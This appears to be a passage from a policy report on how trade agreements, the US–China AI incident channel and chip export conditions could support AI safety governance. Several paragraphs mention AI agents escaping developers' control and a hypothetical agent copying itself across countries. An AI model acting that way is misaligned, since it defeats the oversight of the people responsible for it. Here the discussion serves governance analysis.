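The simplest way to save time is to invite fewer governments. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore launched talks on the DEPA in May 2019 and signed it 13 months later. They were small, open economies that already agreed on most of the subject. The agreement is fully binding on its parties but not on other countries, and none of the three founders is home to a leading frontier developer. Expansion is also slow. South Korea applied to join in September 2021 and became a party in May 2024, so joining took more than twice as long as the original negotiations.

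Amending a treaty can take as long as negotiating a new one. An amendment to the Agreement on Electronic Commerce needs consensus in the parties' committee and then acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. If it changes any party's rights or obligations, it binds only those that accept it. Parties can therefore end up with different rules, as WTO members did when the WTO amended its agreement on intellectual property. Côte d'Ivoire was using the new version and neighbouring Ghana the old one, according to Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023). If countries updated a computing threshold for AI this way, a developer could avoid the new limit by moving its training run to a country that hadn't accepted it.

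Putting the threshold in an annex that a committee can change would avoid this problem. The treaty might require each party to test every model above the threshold, and leave the number to the standing committee that some advocates propose. A new number would bind every party as soon as the committee adopted it, but the parties' parliaments would no longer vote on each change. Many governments would accept that for a technical figure, but fewer would let a committee decide whether a company may release its model.

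If the committee decides by consensus, one government can keep an outdated number in place to protect its own developer. If it decides by majority, governments will probably demand a right to opt out, and those with the most powerful AI companies would be the most likely to use it. The committee also has to meet often enough to keep up with AI. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce requires at least one meeting a year, and METR's trend implies that time horizons increase tenfold in that time.

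Review clauses are easier to agree on because they don't commit anyone to a change. The parties to the Agreement on Electronic Commerce must review it within two years of its entry into force, or by mid-2029 if it enters into force on target. They may then negotiate on subjects left over from the original talks or raise new ones, so AI and source code could both be added at that point. The existing rules remain in full force in the meantime. But a party can satisfy the clause by attending the review and refusing every proposal.

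An expiry date puts more pressure on governments, because the rule disappears if they do nothing. Yaoundé shows the danger of this. Jose observes that regular renewals had turned the ban on digital duties into leverage in other negotiations. A safety rule that lapsed unless every party agreed to renew it would give each of them the same leverage. A government could, for example, threaten to let AI testing end unless it got a better deal on beef. A rule that continued until the parties agreed to replace it would be safer.

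Memoranda and joint statements are the fastest method, because officials can usually conclude them without a vote in parliament. Bryant (2026), the British trade minister, told Parliament that after the ban lapsed, the United Kingdom and 22 other members promised to keep it among themselves until the General Council met in May. At that meeting, the United States presented a statement by 19 members that extended the promise from 8 May, according to the WTO's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum* (2026). The statement had 23 signatories by the end of the month. Australia and Singapore similarly used a memorandum to update their cooperation on AI in 2024.

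These texts have almost no legal force. The 1998 ban was only a declaration, and no member could have brought a WTO dispute over a breach of it. Yet no member charged duties on electronic transmissions in almost 28 years. Jose thinks the declaration deterred some governments, but that the difficulty of collecting the duties mattered more. A memorandum on AI would be easier to break, since a government could simply not share a test result. It would work best where both sides gain from cooperating, for example by comparing methods for testing the same model.

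Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally, before they have finished approving it. The EU and South Korea applied most of their free trade agreement from July 2011, although it did not enter into force until December 2015. Companies got lower tariffs more than four years early, and each side could hold the other to its promises. The main weakness is that a government can usually end provisional application by giving notice, which is easier than leaving a treaty it has ratified.

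Under the interim arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, each government still has to ratify the agreement, but the group doesn't have to wait for the WTO's other members. The group has copied the WTO's dispute rules into an annex, but the parties' own committee replaces the WTO body that adopts rulings, and arbitrators hear appeals because the Appellate Body has no judges. The promises remain formally enforceable. But the annex also replaces the rules' references to other WTO agreements with references to this one, so a government that won a case could apparently retaliate only by withdrawing benefits under this agreement, such as duty-free downloads, and not by raising its ordinary tariffs on the loser's cars or steel.

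The group has also had to defend its use of the WTO's staff. Pakistan told the General Council in July that it had no problem with the agreement's content but objected to the Director-General and secretariat serving a treaty that members had not approved, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). India warned that the arrangement could set a precedent. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States argued that the Director-General had no authority to receive the governments' acceptances, and that the EU replied that she did. A group that wanted to adopt AI safety rules this way should expect the same dispute and would be wise to arrange its own secretariat in advance.

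## Do trade talks reach the United States and China?

Trade talks reach the United States and China, but most trade agreements with AI clauses do not. The two countries have no free trade agreement with each other, and neither is a party to the DEPA or to Singapore's other early digital economy agreements. But in September 2026, the officials who negotiate their tariffs also discussed AI, and a few days later the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their previous official talks on AI, a single meeting in 2024, ended without agreement. No panel can enforce the new promises, and neither government appears to have said publicly which incidents it would report.

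### The membership gap

Most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese, but the seven early trade agreements that mention AI are mostly between other countries. The United States joined none of them, and China joined one, its 2019 agreement with Mauritius. The United Kingdom is a partial exception, because Google DeepMind is based in London and the British government has agreed AI provisions with Singapore, New Zealand and Australia.

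China applied to join the CPTPP in September 2021 and the DEPA that November, and both applications still appear to be pending. Joining the DEPA would commit China to little on AI, but it would give Chinese officials a regular place to discuss AI with Singapore, South Korea, Chile and New Zealand. The United States would not be part of those discussions because it has never joined the DEPA. It is also outside the CPTPP, having withdrawn from that agreement's predecessor in 2017.

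The main trade treaty the United States and China share is the WTO's. It contains no commitments specifically on AI, and the United States can still block a ruling by appealing it to the Appellate Body, which has no members. A group of WTO members negotiated an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, but the United States could not support the text.

They also signed a narrower bilateral deal in January 2020, usually called Phase One, which covers areas including intellectual property, financial services and Chinese purchases of American goods. No independent panel rules on disputes. If officials cannot settle a complaint, the complaining government may suspend some of its own obligations or take another proportionate measure. If the other government thinks this was done in bad faith, its only recourse is to leave the deal. A binding US–China promise on AI might well work the same way, with each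 government judging the other's conduct. That would be quicker than a WTO dispute, but an accusation about a secret training run could end the whole agreement.

### From Beijing to Washington

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, and the best-documented results of the meeting concern trade. One is a Board of Trade, where officials work out tariff cuts on about $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. A similar Board of Investment is to discuss American companies' access to the Chinese market and more predictable treatment for Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither board has a published role in AI safety.

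AI entered the economic talks on 20 September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York, and they "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Commerce Ministry's spokesman called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to 焦 and 王's report for China National Radio, *商务部：中美第八轮经贸磋商达成多项共识* (2026). He Lifeng and Bessent led the dialogue. The same round of talks covered tariff cuts, the two boards and an extension of the tariff truce.

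*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had concentrated on the incident channel in those meetings. The two governments announced the channel at the end of the state visit, along with a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the text from China's State Council. The White House also used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and reported that both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text used "AI".

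The difference in terminology probably matters little, because both governments plainly meant the technology in general. The missing details matter more. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would lead a government to use the channel, or what it would tell the other government. If an American company lost control of an AI agent that was copying itself to computers in several countries, nothing in the published sentences would oblige the US government to tell China.

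The trade results were more specific. The two sides extended the truce by two months, and the White House said China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported during the visit that Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. An incident channel suited both positions because it does not limit what companies may build or release.

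### What became of the November dialogue

It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place as a separate meeting. On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the question to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session.

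Chinese expectations for the November AI dialogue had been fairly detailed. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces a commentary from an account run by China's state broadcaster, which had spoken to people close to the Chinese negotiators. They said time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggested terms that an enforceable reporting duty would need. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a side that did not report.

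In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The international network of AI institutes does similar work, but China has not joined it. If American and Chinese testers compared methods, each government would better understand what the other meant by a dangerous model.

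Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement both as requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as barring AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second, narrower one. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

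Trump gave a different summary in a television interview. He said both countries thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a result on testing models before release or a list of incidents for the channel. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

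Abiri considers the September agreements a good start but wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because a channel for incidents only becomes useful once something has gone wrong. That is fair, but a prompt warning about a model that has caused harm in one country could still prevent the same harm in another.

### Economic officials in charge

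The same officials run the AI track and the trade talks. Bessent leads for the United States, joined by Greer in New York, and He Lifeng leads for China. The Foreign Ministry publicly supports the dialogue, but its reply in October suggests that it does not manage it. The published accounts do not name a technical body on either side, such as a government AI institute, or an office that would answer a warning at night.

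In 2024, by contrast, officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side in official talks on AI, and a senior Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese side. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at their summit in California in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They were still discussing a second round that August, but it did not take place before Biden left office.

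| | 2024 talks | 2026 talks |
|---|---|---|
| US lead | White House and State Department officials | Treasury Secretary |
| Chinese lead | Foreign Ministry official | Vice-premier responsible for trade talks |
| Setting | Separate meeting in Geneva | Trade consultations, then leaders' summits |
| State of trade | United States announced new tariffs the same day | Tariff truce in force |
| Result of the talks | No joint statement | Incident channel and continuing dialogue agreed |
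| Next meeting | None under Biden | Planned for November; no published account |

The 2026 track has no visible legal tie to trade. The official statements do not make the AI dialogue or the channel conditional on the truce, tariff cuts or Chinese purchases. Both could continue if the truce lapsed, and if one government ignored the channel, the other would gain no treaty right to raise tariffs. But AI and trade are linked politically, because the same officials handle both, often in the same round of talks, and the Commerce Ministry describes the first AI dialogue as part of the trade mechanism.

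The talks therefore lack most of what attracts advocates of AI clauses to trade agreements. They have produced no binding text, panel or agreed penalty, but they do provide regular access to decision-makers. Asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI globally, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

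### Did trade help?

People who favour linking AI safety to trade argue that trade gives rival leaders a reason to meet. The 2026 record supports this argument. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and officials expected a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two governments agreed on an incident channel six days after their first AI dialogue in New York. In 2024, diplomats from the two countries held a meeting solely on AI, but no comparable series of summits followed.

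However, trade was probably not the main reason for the agreement. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a set of predictions by fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes growing demands from American lawmakers for new rules and a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their developers' control. These developments gave both governments a reason to want a warning system, and the trade talks gave them an early opportunity to agree on one. Without them, a similar visit might have produced only agreements on coal and soybeans.

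Trade may also help by building trust on easier subjects. In Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought agriculture would be easier to advance than AI or chip controls and expected early results there to build mutual trust. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and planned a working group on agriculture, so officials will at least talk regularly. But two governments can trade farm goods for decades without learning how to warn each other that a laboratory has lost control of an AI model.

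Supporters also argue that trade gives governments concessions to exchange. For instance, one government could lower a tariff in return for access to the other's test results. Nothing published in 2026 shows such an exchange. The two governments exchanged trade concessions for other trade concessions, and their AI promises required little of either side. The argument is therefore untested, though it may be right for a more demanding promise, such as accepting inspectors, which neither government has offered.

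Trade promises between the two countries are also sometimes fulfilled late. In September Bessent said that China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but lagging on $17 billion of other farm goods, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). US officials also complained about deliveries of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Bessent could identify the shortfall in farm goods because the promise specified an amount. The promise to communicate about AI incidents specifies no amount, so neither side could easily show that the other was falling behind.

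### Safety as a bargaining chip

Critics expect a government to use safety talks to get something it wants more, above all advanced chips. Lewis predicted before the September summit that each side would press for concessions while making as few as possible. If China offered to report incidents only in return for better chips, the United States would get no warnings if it refused, and if it accepted, it could speed up the development of the models it was worried about.

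The 2026 record gives some reason for concern but no example of such a trade. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the summits in Beijing and Washington, so chip sellers were represented at both. Yet the US government tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents still discussed AI. Bessent said that competition over the technology would not affect the military understanding. He has an interest in presenting the talks as a success, but the sequence of events is consistent with his claim.

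Chinese officials would probably raise American chip restrictions even if AI safety were moved out of the trade talks, because they see those restrictions as part of AI policy. In Geneva in 2024, China complained about technology restrictions to an American delegation that had no mandate to negotiate tariffs. Separate talks might still make it harder to exchange a safety promise for a soybean order, since different officials would be responsible for each.

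The rivalry could also limit what the two sides tell each other. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that thinks this way will hesitate to tell China how someone defeated an American model's safeguards, because Chinese hackers might use the method. The same worry would arise in any venue, but a rule letting each side withhold working attack methods would reduce it.

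Other fellows in the same collection disagree about how much common ground exists. Kevin Allison expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks, because the two governments define risk differently and Beijing cares most about protecting the Communist Party. The governments agreed to something close to that. Emily Otto sees a shared interest in keeping control of AI, since either government would try frantically to stop a system that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. These views are compatible, because a government can disagree with its rival about harmful speech and still want to know that a model has escaped.

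### What if tariffs rise again?

The second main criticism is that safety talks attached to trade will collapse when the trade relationship does. The events of 2026 don't show whether this is right, because the truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, held throughout the year. BigGo Finance reported that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, but Reuters, in the article AsiaOne carried, reported that its future would be decided at the Miami summit. If the truce ends and the AI meetings continue, the criticism will look much weaker.

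The 2024 talks don't clearly support either side of the argument. On 14 May, the day the delegations met in Geneva, the Biden administration announced much higher tariffs on several Chinese products, including a 100 per cent tariff on electric cars. The talks went ahead, which suggests that a tariff increase need not stop a meeting already under way. But no second round followed. The tariffs, chip restrictions, the American election and the lack of any result worth building on may all have contributed.

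Cooperation on cybersecurity has a longer record. In September 2015, after the United States had threatened sanctions, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They also planned a hotline. Security researchers recorded fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, though the decline had started the year before. By late 2018, during the first trade war, US officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Elly Rostoum, another of the fellows, thinks the deal has largely lost whatever force it had. The case suggests that economic pressure can produce a security promise quickly but may not sustain it.

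### Would a military channel be safer?

Some critics would therefore treat AI incidents like military crises, with a permanent line between designated officers and no connection to tariffs. Their model is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It did not depend on friendly relations or an exchange of concessions. Each side kept it because a mistaken belief about the other could have started a nuclear war. An AI agent attacking a power grid could create similar confusion, because the victim might not know whether a foreign government had ordered the attack.

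The security track has also produced at least one clear statement on AI without help from trade talks. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower than the one Bessent described in 2026, but both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

But military channels between the United States and China have not been reliable. China cancelled several military meetings and suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Separating a channel from tariffs would protect it from trade disputes but not from disputes over Taiwan.

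A military line would also reach the wrong people in many AI incidents. A company's engineers would probably be the first to notice a stolen model or an out-of-control agent, and the company would have to tell a civilian agency before anyone could warn another country. A defence ministry could help with an attack on military systems, but it might be slow to alert a private chatbot company.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for the two governments to make a habit of talking. Regular practice would help under either model. Officials could send a test message every week and rehearse an invented incident twice a year, so that the people who receive the first real warning know what to do with it.

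Trade officials could still negotiate the arrangement, since they already have access, and then hand its daily work to technical and security staff. The two governments could also promise not to suspend the channel during disputes over other issues. Such a promise might not hold in a serious crisis, as China's conduct in 2022 shows, but it would make it harder to justify suspending the channel because of a dispute over soybeans.

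## Could access to markets and chips be made conditional on safety?

Governments could make access to markets and chips conditional on safety, and the 1987 ozone treaty suggests that such conditions can help draw countries into an agreement. WTO rules would probably allow them if every country could qualify on equal terms. Countries would make their safety promises in a separate agreement and use trade only to enforce them. No government appears to set such conditions yet. The United States already uses tariffs, chips and access to AI models to influence other countries' technology policies, but its terms mostly concern its rivalry with China.

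### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose governments regulate frontier AI well enough. Certified countries would not buy AI products from uncertified countries or sell chips to them. The plan does not cover AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

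Aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. Mexico failed that assessment in 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until it passed again in 2023. The limit applied to every Mexican airline, however careful, so the whole industry had a reason to want a better regulator.

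The plan starts with the new organisation agreeing minimum standards, which each government would write into national law. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU adds extra duties. They would have to describe the training method, data and hardware to the regulator beforehand. Companies that train large models would need a second licence, which would depend on their security and past compliance. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators would have to account for the chips, report customers who train frontier models, and turn away unlicensed developers.

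The organisation would then check whether each country had adopted the rules and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies directly, which would make it harder for a foreign inspector to steal a developer's secrets. It would also mean the organisation depended on governments to be strict with their own leading companies.

Certified countries would enforce the standards through their trade laws, allowing the sale of an AI product only if every country in its supply chain was certified. They would also use export controls to refuse export licences for chips and models bound for uncertified countries. However, a certificate would not guarantee access to chips, because exporting countries could keep their other restrictions. China could adopt every safety rule and still be refused chips, in which case the offer of chips would give it no reason to adopt the rules.

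Treaties are often weak because each member would rather let another bear the cost of a trade fight. Trager and colleagues suggest addressing this by making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. If Brazil stopped supervising its data centres and lost its certificate, Canada would have to stop selling it chips or risk losing its own. Members would then need to make a political effort to avoid enforcement rather than to start it. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could break down if a large market left, because other members would no longer gain much by staying.

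The plan assumes that the countries with advanced AI already regulate it. In the United States, the federal government still relies mainly on voluntary commitments, so a strict organisation might have to refuse it a certificate. Members would then lose access to most of the leading models, and American companies design most of the chips. If necessary, the plan would start with a small group of countries. They could agree on standards, but their threat to close their markets would put little pressure on other countries unless the group included the EU or another large economy.

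The other practical difficulty is that customs officers can't tell whether uncertified AI was used somewhere in a product's supply chain. If an engineer designed a car's brakes with help from an uncertified chatbot, for example, the finished car wouldn't show it. Members could avoid this problem by restricting only AI services and products that contain an AI model, but an uncertified country could then profit from dangerous AI by selling ordinary goods made with it.

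### Chips as leverage

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would rely more on hardware than on markets. The United States and its democratic allies would offer other countries a package of three commitments: members would regulate frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe models, and keep dangerous capabilities away from countries outside the group. A member that broke the rules could lose access to chips and frontier models.

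The leverage comes from the unusual concentration of the chip industry. O'Keefe reports that the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, was the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Officials can also count chips at a port much more easily than they can trace how a chatbot helped design a car.

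Sharing benefits is meant to make the rules worth accepting, especially for poorer countries. The benefits could be cheap access to models, reserved computing power, or cash. But a country might accept a data centre, then leave the agreement and keep the chips. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that a departing member cannot easily keep, which favours access to a hosted model over a copy of its weights.

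The plan works best if private companies do most of the development and governments supervise them honestly. O'Keefe doubts that both conditions will last, since governments may build frontier models themselves or go easy on a national champion. He leaves open whether China should be able to join. If China makes enough good chips of its own, the threat to withhold foreign ones will be much weaker.

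*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a stricter agreement that would cap the computing power used in training. China and the NATO members would sign it and press other countries to do the same. Violations might lead to sanctions. But Finke assumes pessimistically that signatories could not switch off one another's data centres, and expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. On that view, trade pressure would do more to get smaller countries to join than to make the United States and China comply.

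Trade measures may also take effect too slowly. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, which is why Finke suggests four months' notice for leaving the agreement. A country that had already stockpiled chips could start a forbidden training run before a ban on new sales made any difference.

A group that controls exports also has to decide whether to include its rivals. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate controls on weapons and technology with military uses, includes Russia and makes decisions by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note that other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. O'Keefe would start with a group more like Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, through which the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. A group of allies can update its list faster, but it will have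 more trouble persuading China that the list is about safety.

### What the ozone treaty did

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for using trade to enforce a safety agreement. Governments adopted it in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. From 1990 its parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals from countries outside the treaty. They later banned exports to those countries too, and imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosol cans. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied with the rules.

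Every UN member state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. South Korea, which exported cars, refrigerators and electronics, is the usual example of the trade restrictions at work. It joined in 1992, shortly before the ban on products took effect. But the treaty also offered money. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries agreed to a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Chemical companies were meanwhile developing those substitutes, so joining became cheaper every year. The trade restrictions probably helped, but nobody can say how many countries would have stayed out without them.

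The negotiators also considered a ban much like the one Trager and colleagues propose. The treaty required its parties to study whether they could ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards that factories had cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993 the parties decided that this was not feasible. A ban on goods designed or made with the help of AI would raise the same problem on a much larger scale, because it could cover almost any product.

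Ozone-depleting chemicals were easier to control in other ways. A fairly small number of companies made them, and an inspector could test a canister. A frontier model reaches its customers over the internet, and a thief can copy its weights in hours. Countries also gave up little by joining, because a refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold. A country that limits its most capable models may give up military power, scientific discoveries and growth, and it has no substitute that provides all of these safely. Chips are the closest match to CFCs, since few companies make them and they have to be physically shipped across borders.

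No WTO member has brought a dispute over the protocol's trade restrictions. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that a smaller group's restrictions would go unchallenged, because every country joined the protocol and none was left outside to object.

### Turtles and the law on import bans

A country shut out of the market could complain that the restrictions broke WTO rules. Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that the restrictions would probably be lawful under the general exceptions, including the one for measures necessary to protect life or health. They add that standards from the new organisation would help, because the TBT Agreement favours rules based on international standards.

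That last point depends on which countries may join the group that sets the standard. In a 2012 ruling on "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a group's standard as international because new countries could join only by invitation. A standard from an AI organisation limited to democracies, or to American allies, would probably not count as international for the same reason.

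The closest case on import bans is *US–Shrimp*. Shrimp nets drown sea turtles, and a 1989 American law banned shrimp imports from countries that the US government had not certified as protecting the turtles. In practice, to be certified, a country had to require its boats to fit their nets with a device that let turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The shrimp on sale were the same whether or not a turtle had drowned, so the case concerned how foreigners caught the shrimp and how their governments regulated the fishing.

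The Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that a government could in principle justify a ban of this kind. The United States still lost because of how it had applied the law. It demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, without asking whether a different one would protect turtles equally well. It negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the four Asian complainants. It also gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt, but gave the complainants about four months.

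The United States kept the ban but revised its guidelines to accept foreign programmes comparable in effect. It also offered to negotiate a turtle treaty in the Indian Ocean region. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised policy. The United States had to try in good faith to negotiate a treaty, but it did not have to complete one.

An AI certification scheme could follow these rulings fairly closely. It should accept different laws that achieve the same level of safety, give every country similar time and help, and let any country apply. The gambling case suggests that a government need not negotiate before it blocks a dangerous service. Under *US–Shrimp*, however, a government that negotiates with some affected countries should make a comparable effort with the others.

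Part of the ruling creates a problem for a scheme that certifies countries instead of companies. The judges objected that the United States had turned away shrimp caught with the approved device merely because the boats came from an uncertified country. A careful AI developer in a country with weak laws could make the same objection. Letting such developers qualify through an independent audit would make the scheme easier to defend, but it would also give them less reason to press their governments for better laws.

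### Security exceptions and chip controls

WTO rules generally forbid bans on exports as well as imports, so a government that blocks chip exports also needs a justification. Governments usually invoke a security exception, which lets them depart from trade rules to protect their essential security interests. The exception for goods covers nuclear materials, arms and supplies for armed forces, and action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies.

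A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in *Russia–Transit*. Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and other countries. The panel held that judges may decide whether an emergency exists, which it described as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. The government then has wide freedom to choose its response, as long as it acts in good faith and the measure is plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly met the description.

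World Trade Organization panels ruled against the United States on similar reasoning in December 2022. The United States had imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium in 2018, arguing that cheap imports were weakening industries its armed forces needed. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained. The panels found that a worldwide glut of steel was not serious enough to count as an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, so the rulings never took effect.

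Trager and colleagues cite the security exceptions but do not discuss these limits. Under the two sets of rulings, the exceptions fit restrictions on a military rival better than they fit a general safety scheme. The United States could point to heightened tension with China, or argue that Chinese forces would use the chips. It would struggle to show an emergency in its relations with a friendly country that had only failed to license its data centres. The general exceptions would be the better defence in that case, because they depend on the danger of the product rather than on relations between the two governments.

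China has challenged the American chip controls at the WTO, but the complaint appears never to have gone beyond consultations or produced a ruling. China requested the consultations in December 2022, two months after the United States introduced broad restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to judge national security. If a panel ruled for China, the United States could leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is not functioning. China may also be wary of a narrow reading of the national security exception, since it defends its own export controls on metals on national security grounds.

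### Is current practice about safety or rivalry?

Several recent American measures put conditions on trade or technology. A simple test of them is whether an excluded country could get access by making its AI safer.

The AI diffusion rule came closest to making access to chips conditional on safety. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to control sales of the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced model weights. The rule sorted countries into three groups: close allies, which faced almost no restrictions; countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia; and a large middle group (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Companies in the middle group could buy more chips if their data centres met security standards. Those standards would have protected weights from theft, but they did not require anyone to test what a model could do. The Trump administration dropped the rule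 in May 2025, before the government had enforced it.

That October the United States signed agreements on reciprocal trade with Malaysia and Cambodia, and similar deals with other governments followed. The partners accepted American tariffs well above earlier levels to avoid still higher ones. Malaysia and Cambodia also agreed to cooperate with American export controls on sensitive technology and to keep their companies from supplying buyers the United States had cut off. The United States may end Malaysia's deal and raise tariffs again if Malaysia signs a trade agreement with a country that threatens essential American interests. These terms concern economic and national security and do not require either partner to regulate frontier AI. Still, the agreements show that a large economy can obtain changes in technology policy in return for lower tariffs, and it could seek safety rules the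 same way.

Pax Silica, an American-led group of governments concerned with AI supply chains, began in December 2025. The declaration they signed that month opens with a shared commitment to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security", according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The signatories also promise to reduce excessive dependencies, protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control", and try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, according to passages quoted by the Lokmat Times. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, called it an economic security coalition. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* says it aims to compete with China.

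Ten more signatories joined Pax Silica in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration on AI policy under the initiative, committing themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A group that made access conditional on safety would need roughly the opposite promise. A country could read the declaration as advice to avoid the licences that Trager and colleagues want, though nothing suggests that the United States will withhold chips from a signatory that regulates strictly.

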